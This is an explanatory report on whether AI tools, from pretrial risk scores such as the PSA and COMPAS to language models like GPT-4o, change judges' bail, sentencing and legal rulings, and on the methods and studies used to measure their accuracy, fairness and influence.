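# Whether AI assistance changes judges' decisions, sentencing and trust in rulings, and how to measure it

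## What AI assistance in court is, and what has to be compared

AI assistance in court is any computed score, recommendation or text given to a judge or court officer who still makes the decision. The older form is the risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again. US courts consult these scores when deciding who waits for trial at home, what sentence to impose and who leaves prison early. The newer form is the language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. Judges use it for research, summaries, checking and drafting.

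Economists, criminologists, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists study whether AI assistance changes rulings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores and found it scattered across disciplines with different terms and assumptions. They sorted the studies by the question each one answers, which is useful because a tool can predict well without changing rulings.

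### The tools and where they enter

Risk scores are used in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused person goes home until trial and on what terms. Cash bail requires a deposit, while a signature bond requires only a signed promise. Missing a court date or being rearrested before trial counts as pretrial misconduct. After a conviction, the court imposes a sentence, and a parole board may later decide whether to release the prisoner early.

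The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a bail tool whose scoring method is public. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) supports courts that use it. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the tool from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 American jurisdictions, and that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah adopted it statewide. The PSA uses nine factors: age at arrest, a violent current charge, another charge already pending, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. A fixed table of points converts these into three outputs, and APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the factors used for each.

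| What the PSA estimates | Output | Factors that count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing a court date | Scale of 1 to 6 | Pending charge; any prior conviction; missed court dates, recent and older |
| New arrest | Scale of 1 to 6 | Age; pending charge; prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions; recent missed court dates; prior incarceration |
| New arrest for violence | Flag, on or off | Violent current charge, and whether the person is also 20 or younger; pending charge; any prior conviction; prior violent convictions |

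APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows staff to fill in the sheet using adult records only, and nothing that the person tells them in an interview. Two violent convictions from a single incident count as two. The sheet leaves out the person's job, family and any good excuse, though the judge may well hear about all of them from the lawyers.

Each jurisdiction that uses the PSA writes its own Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that attaches conditions of release to scores. The recommendation comes from this grid, not from the score itself, so two counties can give a person the same score but recommend different conditions. McLean County, Illinois, adopted the PSA in January 2016 together with a "Decision Making Framework" of this kind, according to *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025). A study of how "the PSA" affects judges in such a county measures the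 combined effect of the score and the grid, and a disappointing result may be due to either.

COMPAS is the other American tool that dominates the debate. It uses the criminal record and a questionnaire to produce a score from 1 to 10. Equivant, which sells it, has published little about how the score is calculated. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that researchers who tried to reconstruct the formula found something close to a linear one, in which each factor adds or subtracts its own fixed amount.

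That is typical of deployed risk scores, most of which are weighted sums. Each factor, such as a pending charge or a missed hearing, adds a set number of points, and the total determines the risk band. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that fits each factor's weight to past outcomes, and are rounded to whole numbers so that staff can score by hand. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a tool from the 1990s that courts and probation services use around the world, came out of clinical psychology and also predates the machine-learning approach. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning system in real use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Such systems may be rare partly because machine learning helps most when there are many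 inputs that interact in complex ways, as in images or text, and a criminal record can be reduced to a few facts. So "AI" in a bail study usually means arithmetic that a clerk could do on paper, and findings about it should not be taken as findings about language models.

A court could derive a sentencing recommendation from a defendant's risk, much as a matrix turns PSA scores into release conditions, or from past judgments. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an overview of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, describes systems that find patterns in judges' past decisions, including sentences, and generate recommendations from them. China's Same Type Case Reference system searches for similar cases, analyses them and drafts judgments. A risk score can be checked against what later happens, but a recommendation built from past sentences summarises what other judges have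 done, so no later event can show whether a judge was right to depart from it.

Courts can use language-model assistants for any work that involves reading documents, including civil judgments. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, moved from a domestic-violence court to a civil one in 2025 and planned from the start to use AI because the work was high-volume and repetitive. He insists that his team checks everything, according to Galf (2026), *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) counted 82 court projects that generate text, 57 that predict or classify and 17 that do both, and its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) lists 92 projects in regular use. Judges in England and Wales have Microsoft Copilot on their official platform, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and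 justice* (2026), and Pakistani judges have tried an assistant also called JudgeGPT.

### One bail hearing, several questions

Suppose a 22-year-old named Pruitt is in county jail, accused of stealing a bicycle. He has another theft charge pending and missed a court date last year, but he has no convictions. His PSA scores are 4 out of 6 for both missing court and new arrest, with no violence flag, and the recommendation in the county's matrix is a signature bond. The judge is personally inclined to require $2,000, which Pruitt does not have.

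Does the tool predict well? To find out, a researcher takes people whom the court released and counts how many missed a hearing. Suppose it was 10 in 100 of those with a score of 1, 30 in 100 of those with a 4, and 50 in 100 of those with a 6. Then the score sorts people by risk, and the answer is yes. (Most people with Pruitt's score still turn up.)

Whether the tool predicts better than the judge is a separate question, because she has more information. Pruitt's sister is in the courtroom and promises to drive him to the next hearing. He also slouches and scowls, which may mean nothing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). X is the recorded facts, U is useful information outside the record, such as the sister's promise, and ε is noise, such as the scowl or the judge's own tiredness. The functions f and g are the ways the tool and the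 judge turn these inputs into a forecast. The judge can predict worse than the tool because noise misleads her or because she weighs the recorded facts inconsistently, and she can predict better because of U. The figures 10, 30 and 50 don't show whether she does better or worse. This is also hard to check, because if Pruitt stays in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come to court. Researchers call this gap in the data the selective labels problem.

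Even if the score is more accurate than the judge, she may decide exactly as she would have without it. She might never read the sheet, or she might read it, disagree and set cash bail anyway. The second case is an override, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. To find out whether the tool changes decisions, a researcher has to compare what judges do with it and without it. The tool's accuracy is not part of that comparison.

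Suppose the sheet changes her decision and Pruitt goes home on a signature bond. The new decision will look better if he comes to court and like a mistake if he doesn't, though one case proves little. Across many cases, somebody has to decide how many missed hearings are worth one person needlessly in jail, and no data set contains the answer. Judges also have legitimate aims that a risk score leaves out, such as deterrence and just punishment in sentencing. Researchers call these aims omitted payoffs, and a judge who overrides a score to serve one of them has not made a prediction error.

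Trust can rise or fall separately from all of this. Pruitt may come to every hearing, and the bicycle's owner may still feel that a points table is no way to do justice. People could also accept a poor ruling because a number supports it. Court records don't show whether people trust a ruling, so researchers have to ask them.

Whether a tool predicts better than a judge doesn't settle whether it improves her decisions. A tool that predicts slightly worse than she does can still help if its mistakes fall in different cases from hers and she can tell when to follow it.

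### How researchers make the comparison

Pruitt gets one hearing, and the judge either has the sheet or does not, so nobody can observe what she would have decided otherwise. A validation study follows people after release and compares their conduct with their scores. It avoids this problem only because it does not measure the judge's reaction. A study of how assistance changes decisions needs some way to estimate what the judge would have decided in the hearing that did not happen.

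In a randomised trial, a computer randomly chooses the cases in which the judge gets the score sheet, and the remaining cases serve as the comparison. With enough cases, the two groups contain much the same mix of people, charges and evidence, so if judges demand cash bail less often in one group, by more than chance would explain, the sheet is the cause. However, a judge who sees scores in half her cases may start to apply the tool's criteria in the other half, which makes the measured effect smaller than the true effect.

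In a natural experiment, researchers use something in the court's own routine that splits similar cases almost as arbitrarily as random assignment would. This might be the date a tool was introduced. McLean County began using the PSA on 11 January 2016, so researchers could compare people arrested shortly before and shortly after that date. It might also be a cut-off in the matrix, where the advice differs for nearly identical defendants on either side. Both comparisons depend on the assumption that nothing else differs between the groups. If a new chief prosecutor had taken office that same January, for example, the before-and-after comparison could not separate the prosecutor's effect from the PSA's.

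A simulated-case study has no real defendant. A researcher writes Pruitt's file, sends it to 200 judges and attaches the score to half the copies. All the judges decide the same case, and the researcher can include a wrong score to see who follows it, which would be indefensible if someone's liberty were at stake. But no one goes to jail, no lawyer argues, and the participants are often students or members of the public because judges are hard to recruit. Their decisions may therefore differ from those judges make in court.

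### How many judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few surveys of judges' use of language models and AI research tools to use a random sample. In December 2025, the researchers emailed 502 judges drawn at random from 1,738 American federal judges, and 112 (22.3%) responded. Of those, 38.4% had never used any of twelve listed AI tools in their work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common task, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Very few judges reported using the tools for the ruling itself. Of the 110 who answered the question about tasks, 4.5% selected "inform decisions", 1.8% (two judges) selected "make decisions", and 1.8% selected drafting documents filed in cases.

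In the same survey, judges' answers depended on how the question was worded. When asked about tasks instead of named products, 51% said that they did not use AI in their work, but fifteen of these judges had just reported using at least one of the listed tools, three of them every week. Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about nine percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. It does not account for the 390 judges who never replied, who may be more enthusiastic about AI than those who did, or more reluctant to admit using it. Judges also cannot reliably report what their clerks do, and several said that they did not know. None of the twelve listed tools is a risk score, so the survey does not measure how often judges consult risk scores.

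Figures for state courts are less reliable. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports that 17% of the 443 judges and court staff surveyed in March and April 2025 by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts said their court was using generative AI. The next round, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), had only 116 respondents and gives no response rate. About half of the judges and law clerks among them used AI for legal research, but just over 10% of all respondents said their court had built AI tools into its operations. The two rounds asked different questions, so the 17% and 10% figures don't show a decline. The 2026 round does suggest that individuals are adopting AI ahead of their courts, mostly through public chatbots. Thomson Reuters sells legal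 AI tools, so these findings should ideally be checked against a second source.

Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reported on interviews the same partnership conducted with 13 American judges in late 2025. Several compared the technology to an intern and gave it only questions whose answer they roughly knew. A judge who already knows the answer is well placed to catch a mistake, but is also unlikely to change her mind.

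The broadest figure from outside the United States, though now old, comes from a UNESCO survey of late 2023 cited in DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026). In it, 44% of judicial professionals in 96 countries, including prosecutors, reported using ChatGPT at work. In Brazil, judges' use is climbing steeply, but only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose it, according to CNJ data from December 2026 reported in Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026). Because so few judges do so, litigants and researchers cannot sort published rulings into aided and unaided by reading them. Researchers have to get usage logs from the court or control who receives the tool.

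## Testing whether a risk score predicts better than judges

Suppose the court in Pruitt's county released only 300 people, 100 each with PSA scores of 1, 4 and 6. As before, 10, 30 and 50 people in those groups, respectively, missed a hearing, for a total of 90. These numbers are enough to calculate most of the measures researchers use.

### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right. A score of 4 can't be right or wrong on its own, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off and count everyone at or above it as a predicted no-show.

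| Rule | Correct predictions | No-shows flagged | People flagged who came to court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag nobody | 210 of 300 (70%) | 0 of 90 | 0 of 210 |
| Flag a score of 6 | 210 of 300 (70%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 50 of 210 (24%) |
| Flag a score of 4 or 6 | 170 of 300 (57%) | 80 of 90 (89%) | 120 of 210 (57%) |

Flagging the sixes is right exactly as often as flagging nobody, even though it picks out more than half of the no-shows. Most people come to court, so predicting that everyone will come is usually right. The problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, used records from Broward County, Florida, in which 11% of people had a new arrest for a violent crime within two years. COMPAS was right in 89% of cases, and so was a rule that predicted no violent arrests.

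The table also shows why choosing a cut-off is partly a moral choice. Moving it from 6 down to 4 catches 30 more no-shows but flags 70 more people who would have come. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If the same ratios held for missed hearings, the benefit of the lower cut-off would slightly exceed the harm at 2.6 (30 × 2.6 = 78, against 70 false alarms) and far exceed it at 15. Someone who thinks a needless stay in jail is as bad as a missed hearing would reject the lower cut-off.

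AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen no-show has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who came to court, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The county's 90 no-shows and 210 attenders make 18,900 possible pairs. The no-show has the higher score in 10,700 of them and the same score in 5,500, so the AUC is (10,700 + 2,750) / 18,900, or 0.71.

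However, AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the tool printed these three groups' chances of missing court as 40%, 60% and 80%. The order is unchanged and the AUC is still 0.71, but a judge would read "60%" on Pruitt's sheet when the true figure is 30%. A tool is well calibrated if its percentages match what happens, so that about 30 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 30% miss court. One check is to divide the predicted number of no-shows by the actual number. The result here is 180 / 90, or 2, while a well-calibrated tool would give 1.

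### What the validation studies found

Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, and Desmarais and colleagues described the results as typically "good to excellent". These labels follow a convention in the field. An AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 counts as good and 0.71 or higher as excellent, according to R Street's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*. The tool in Pruitt's county is excellent by that standard, although half of the people with its worst score came to every hearing.

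For sentencing, the evidence is weaker. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) declined to use such labels because researchers apply them inconsistently. They looked for validations of 11 widely used tools and found 36 studies covering 597,665 people. Small studies and studies by a tool's developers tended to report better performance, so the main analysis included only studies with more than 500 participants and no developer of the tool as an author. The 16 remaining studies reported AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. Six tested the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.69, and only one tested COMPAS. The highest pooled AUC was 0.73, for the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which the US federal courts use for supervising people after conviction. No other tool's was above 0.66. The reviewers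 found no eligible validation for two of the 11 tools, including Indiana's.

Fazel and colleagues also judged that 14 of the 16 studies had a high risk of bias, partly because of how they analysed their data. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for the Static-99, a tool for estimating the risk of sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were, and in the other the ratio was 1.3, with a margin of error that included perfect calibration. So courts know roughly how well these tools rank people, but much less about whether the stated percentages are accurate, and judges are most likely to take those percentages literally.

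Studies also differ in what they count as reoffending. Some use a new arrest, some a new charge and some a new conviction, over periods from one year to ten. None of these is the same as committing a crime. Suppose two men shoplift equally often, but police patrol one man's street every night. Police are more likely to arrest that man, and were in the past too, so he has a longer record and a higher risk score. If they arrest him again, a validation study counts the arrest as a successful prediction, although he shoplifted no more often than the other man. The patrols raised both his score and his chance of arrest, so collecting more data of this kind will not reveal the error.

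Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which depend much less on where the police spend their time. This favours the pretrial evidence over the sentencing evidence. For the same reason, the PSA's scale for missing court deserves more confidence than its scale for new arrests, even if their AUCs are the same.

### The COMPAS dispute and the arithmetic of fairness

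In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS scores given to more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were labelled low risk almost twice as often as black ones. The overall error rate was similar for both groups, according to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), but ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

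Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and now trades as Equivant, replied that the score had predictive parity, meaning that black and white defendants labelled high risk reoffended at about the same rate. Anthony Flores and colleagues showed that COMPAS also passed a test of calibration across the two races. Critics also argued that ProPublica's cut-off for "high risk", a score above 4, was too low, and some preferred 7. Chouldechova reanalysed the data for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above. The gap in error rates persisted at a cut-off of 7, so ProPublica and Northpointe had both described the data correctly.

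A small example shows why this was almost inevitable. Two groups of 1,000 people each have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, 70% of the people a tool labels high risk go on to reoffend (a precision of 0.7), and the tool labels 70% of those who reoffend as high risk (a recall of 0.7).

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
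| All people labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 150 | 90 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label anyway. A member of group A who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one as a similar member of group B, although the tool is equally precise and equally thorough in both groups. Group A has more reoffenders to find, so at equal precision the tool labels more people, makes more false alarms and spreads them over fewer innocent people. Chouldechova gives the general relation:

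false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends. If two groups have the same precision but different values of p, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same recall, unless the tool produces no false positives. A court could require a 13% false positive rate for group A while keeping precision at 0.7, but recall in that group would then fall to 0.3, and the tool would miss 350 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 150.

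In the Broward data the reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so some imbalance was unavoidable for any tool with predictive parity. The formula behind this defence of COMPAS is correct, but it takes the reoffending rate p as given, and the Broward rates count arrests. If police in Broward County were quicker to arrest black residents for the same behaviour, then part of the 12-point gap reflects policing, and a tool that is equally precise about arrests is not equally precise about crime.

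The harm from this imbalance depends on how courts use the label. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The gap in average penalty between non-reoffenders in the two groups is then the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the example above, if a high score adds 12 months, non-reoffenders in group A serve about two months more on average than those in group B. If the judge ignores the score, the gap from this source is zero. Claims that a biased score produces biased rulings therefore need evidence about how judges use the score, as well as about the score itself.

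The dispute also affects how to read older claims that a tool is fair. Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial groups in most studies, but three reported worse prediction for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this conclusion rests on predictive parity, and that comparing false positive rates might have given a different result.

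### Why judges' forecasts are hard to score

To compare a judge's accuracy with the tool's, a researcher would ideally have the judge's forecast for each defendant and check how often those forecasts came true. But court files don't record the forecasts, or what jailed defendants would have done if released.

The missing outcomes are known as the selective labels problem. They matter more because the people whom judges release are not a random sample of all defendants, as *The Selective Labels Problem* points out. Suppose that 100 people in Pruitt's county have a score of 4, and that this time the judge releases only 60 of them, 18 of whom (30%) miss court. The records don't show how many of the 40 in jail would have missed court, so the number could be anything from 0 to 40. It would be 12 if they missed court at the same rate as the people released, but the judge presumably had reasons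 for jailing them. Perhaps several had packed a suitcase and others had no relative to drive them to court. If her reasons were good, the number might be 25. If she was reacting to scowls, it might be 12 or fewer.

If researchers fill in the missing outcomes of detained defendants with those of similar defendants who were released, they treat the judge's private information as worthless, which can make the tool look better than it is. More careful methods exist, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) observes that they all depend on assumptions nobody can verify.

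Researchers see judges' decisions but not their forecasts, which leads to the problem of omitted payoffs. A judge may jail someone to protect a frightened witness, or because she cares more about a small risk of violence than a large risk of a missed hearing, and a researcher may wrongly infer that she expected trouble.

### Simulating release decisions in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the best-known attempt to get around both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They chose bail in New York City because the law there allowed judges to consider only risk, which leaves less room for omitted payoffs than sentencing does. They then trained an algorithm on people whom judges had released, using gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The main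 outcome was failure to appear in court. They call this "crime", which can mislead people who cite the results in arguments about public safety.

The next step compared the algorithm's choices with those of stricter judges. Which judge a New York defendant gets depends largely on who is on duty, so judges who work the same shifts in the same courtroom see a similar mix of people. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 75. If the algorithm jailed the 15 it rated riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, that would leave 75, the same number that the strict judge released. The lenient judge actually released all of these 75, so researchers can check how many missed court without guessing how a jailed person would have behaved. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 75, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to jail.

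This method can only simulate jailing more people than the lenient judges did. To simulate releasing somewhom even those judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in (impute) that person's outcome from other people's outcomes. They repeated the simulation under different assumptions about how much the judges knew that was not in the records.

Every defendant now had an observed or imputed outcome, so the algorithm could rank them all by risk and release the safest first. If it had jailed as many people as the judges did, crime would have fallen by up to 24.7%. If it had released people until crime reached the judges' level, jailing would have fallen by up to 41.9%. These are alternative policies, so a city could not have both gains in full. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.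 The result also held after a check for whether judges were being lenient towards people with jobs or spouses.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, the extra people whom strict judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk, although one would expect them to be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

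Kleinberg and colleagues then built a second model that predicted the judges' decisions rather than misconduct. Releasing people according to this model's predictions produced less crime than the judges' actual decisions. That makes sense if much of a judge's error is noise. A model of her decisions keeps her usual way of weighing a record and leaves out one-off variations, such as those caused by fatigue. So a fair part of the algorithm's advantage may come from consistency, which a points table can provide as well as machine learning can.

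### Mistakes that private information cannot excuse

The judges may still have known things the records lack, and wanted things the researchers did not consider. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) worked out how much of a judge's behaviour this could explain. He asked whether any set of preferences, combined with any private information, would make the judges' decisions consistent with accurate forecasts, so he did not have to assume what judges want.

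For example, a judge might release some defendants with long records, half of whom miss court, and jail others of the same race and age with short records, of whom at most 30% would have missed court. However much she minds missed hearings, she should release people below some level of risk and jail those above it, so the people she releases should be less likely to miss court than the people she jails. Private information could explain why she released a few people with long records, but then those few should have been good risks, and half of them missed court.

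The "at most 30%" again comes from lenient judges, since nobody observes what jailed people would have done. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 people and 20 of them miss court, then at most 30 of the 100 would miss it if everyone were released, even if all 10 she jailed would have done so. A strict judge with the same mix of cases releases 75, and 15 miss court. That leaves at most 15 of the 25 she jailed, or 60%, who would have missed it. The true share may be lower than this ceiling, so the test favors the judge.

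Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe the application in detail in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. They used the same city records as Kleinberg and colleagues, covering November 2008 to November 2013, and narrowed them to 569,265 cases before 265 judges. They tested the 25 busiest judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. For each judge, they sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using a model trained on people whom other judges had released, and looked for contradictions of the kind just described.

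Between five and eight of the 25 judges (20% to 32%) failed the test after a correction for running many tests at once, depending on which characteristics the researchers allowed to influence a judge's preferences. Without the correction, about half failed. The finding that "at least 20%" of judges make systematic prediction mistakes therefore comes from a small group of judges, though they handled 243,118 cases. The figure is a minimum because a judge can predict badly without being inconsistent enough to fail the test. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted rearrests as well as missed hearings, the share rose to at least 64%.

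Where the data allowed an answer, these judges reacted too little to differences in risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. All the largest contradictions involved people in the two lowest or two highest risk bands, and most involved black defendants. The middle six bands showed no detectable inconsistency. If that holds elsewhere, a score would help these judges most with people at either end of the scale and least with people in the middle, like Pruitt.

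Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that the test relies on an assumption about preferences. It assumes that facts outside a chosen list, which might include race, age and the seriousness of the charge, can affect the judge's forecast but not how much she minds jailing someone. A single father of three may be more likely to miss a hearing because a child gets sick, and a humane judge may also be especially reluctant to jail him. If many cases are like his, the test will count compassion as a forecasting error, so omitted payoffs remain a problem, though a smaller one.

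Rambachan and Ludwig compared an algorithm with the judges whose errors had been detected, using a range of values for the social cost of jailing someone who would have come to court. The algorithm did better for most values. When they set that cost between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale, the algorithm brought no improvement or made matters worse, judged by the worst case compatible with the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when the algorithm replaces every judge, including those with no detected errors, whether it does better depends on what the policymaker values.

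The result also depends on the tool. Kleinberg's and Rambachan's algorithms were research models built on a very large set of local records. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendations courts derived from the PSA matched defendants' behaviour less well than judges' unaided decisions did. A New York result about what machine learning could achieve is therefore not evidence that a given points-based score predicts better than the judges in a given court.

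### Asking laypeople to predict

Researchers can also avoid the gaps in court records by asking people to make predictions about defendants whose later conduct is known. Dressel and Farid did this in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and previous offences, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also built a formula with two inputs that did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

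The result is still used as an argument in court. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that several commentators have cited it as proof that risk tools are no more accurate than lay factfinders. If that is right, expert testimony about a score adds nothing to what a judge or jury could work out alone.

But in the experiment, unlike in court, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Lin and colleagues suspected that this feedback had trained the participants, so they repeated the study with 645 new people and gave feedback in only half of the conditions. They also added three other sets of cases, two of them from states that used the Level of Service Inventory-Revised.

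Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid on the original cases, where 48% of defendants reoffended. Participants were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without, against 65% for COMPAS. Feedback made a much bigger difference when reoffending was rare. For violent rearrest, which happened to 11% of people, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83% and participants without it 60%. Participants could have scored 89% by answering "no" every time, but they kept overestimating the risk even though they had been told the 11% figure repeatedly.

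That 29-point gap is partly an artefact of using accuracy as the measure. Someone who ranks defendants sensibly can still have low accuracy if they give too many of them a risk above 50%. The ranking results are a better guide, and they depend on how much information participants had. When given only a few basic facts, people ranked defendants about as well as a statistical model that used the same facts. Lin and colleagues then gave some participants ten further details, on matters such as work, schooling and drinking, which improved the model's rankings but barely improved people's. In one state where 9% of people returned to prison, the half of defendants whom participants thought riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, scarcely better than the 50% expected from random selection. The half that the existing tool rated riskiest contained 74%.

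Judges work in conditions similar to the no-feedback version of Lin and colleagues' study. They rarely hear what became of the people they released, never learn what the people they jailed would have done, and have far more than five facts in front of them, some irrelevant. There is also evidence that judges cope with a full file by ignoring most of it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a rule with only two factors best accounted for the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. However, Lin and colleagues' participants were online workers earning a small bonus for good guesses, and a judge with 20 years on the bench may have learned something they had not.

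The broadest comparison, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), agrees with Lin and colleagues' study. It combined 31 studies containing 45,673 risk ratings and found that tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than people who rated risk without one. The advantage remained after the analysis allowed for weaknesses in the studies. Explicit risk ratings are less likely than court decisions to reflect aims other than predicting reoffending, but results based on them may not carry over to judges' rulings. Overall, a decent tool probably forecasts somewhat better than an average judge working alone, with the clearest advantage where reoffending is rare or the case file is long.

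### From a simulated gain to a real one

Kleinberg and colleagues' figures of 24.7% and 41.9% come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. No judge in the study saw a score. The figures estimate what the city would gain if judges always followed the algorithm's advice, though they are often quoted as what algorithms could do for judges. Rambachan and Ludwig call their own version of this simulation a thought exercise and add that in practice judges will make the final decision.

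Real judges override the advice in many cases, and the overall effect depends on which cases they override. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the algorithm would jail 40 people whom the judge would release, and release 40 whom she would jail. If she follows all of this advice, the number of people jailed stays the same and there are, say, 12 fewer missed hearings. If she accepts half of it at random, she gets about half of the benefit. If she accepts only the advice to jail, because nobody will blame her for caution, then 40 more people are in jail and the predicted drop in crime "with no change in jailing rates" no longer applies to her court. Her decisions could also turn out better than the simulation's if she rejects the algorithm's advice exactly where the defendant's sister has made a credible promise.

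New York restricted when judges may demand money bail in 2019, so judges there can no longer make some of the decisions that the algorithm improved on. A court elsewhere that adopts the PSA would be using a different tool, and its judges have their own habits. Their error rate before they adopted the tool limits how much it could help them.

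## Testing language models' rulings against judges' rulings

Researchers can check a risk score against later events, but they can't check a ruling that way. If a judge holds that Kansas law governs a car accident, or sends a man to prison for six years, nothing that happens afterwards proves her right. A higher court may reverse her, but its decision is also a ruling that can't be checked against later events.

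To test how well language models decide cases, researchers have compared the models' decisions with the answer the researchers consider legally correct, the average decision of a group of judges, or past court rulings. The same model can do very well by one of these benchmarks and poorly by another. In all of this research the model decides alone, so the results don't show what a judge would do with its advice.

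### An answer fixed in advance

Experimenters can write a case in which the law favours one outcome, then vary details that should not matter. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, took such a case from Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who had given it to 31 US federal judges and later to 91 law students. It closely follows a real appeal before the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he had supported. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes. Some participants received an earlier decision holding that this proof was unnecessary, which favours upholding the conviction, while the others received one that required it, which favours reversal. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant, who had either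 expressed deep regret and worked for reconciliation or publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

Posner and Saran ran the May 2024 version of GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations of defendant and precedent. They gave it summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier decision because the full texts exceeded its input limit. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when precedent favoured upholding it and in 76% when precedent favoured reversal. The defendant's character shifted the rate by only 6 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. The judges, by contrast, were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant man, and precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was repentant and precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, compared with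 about 40% of the judges.

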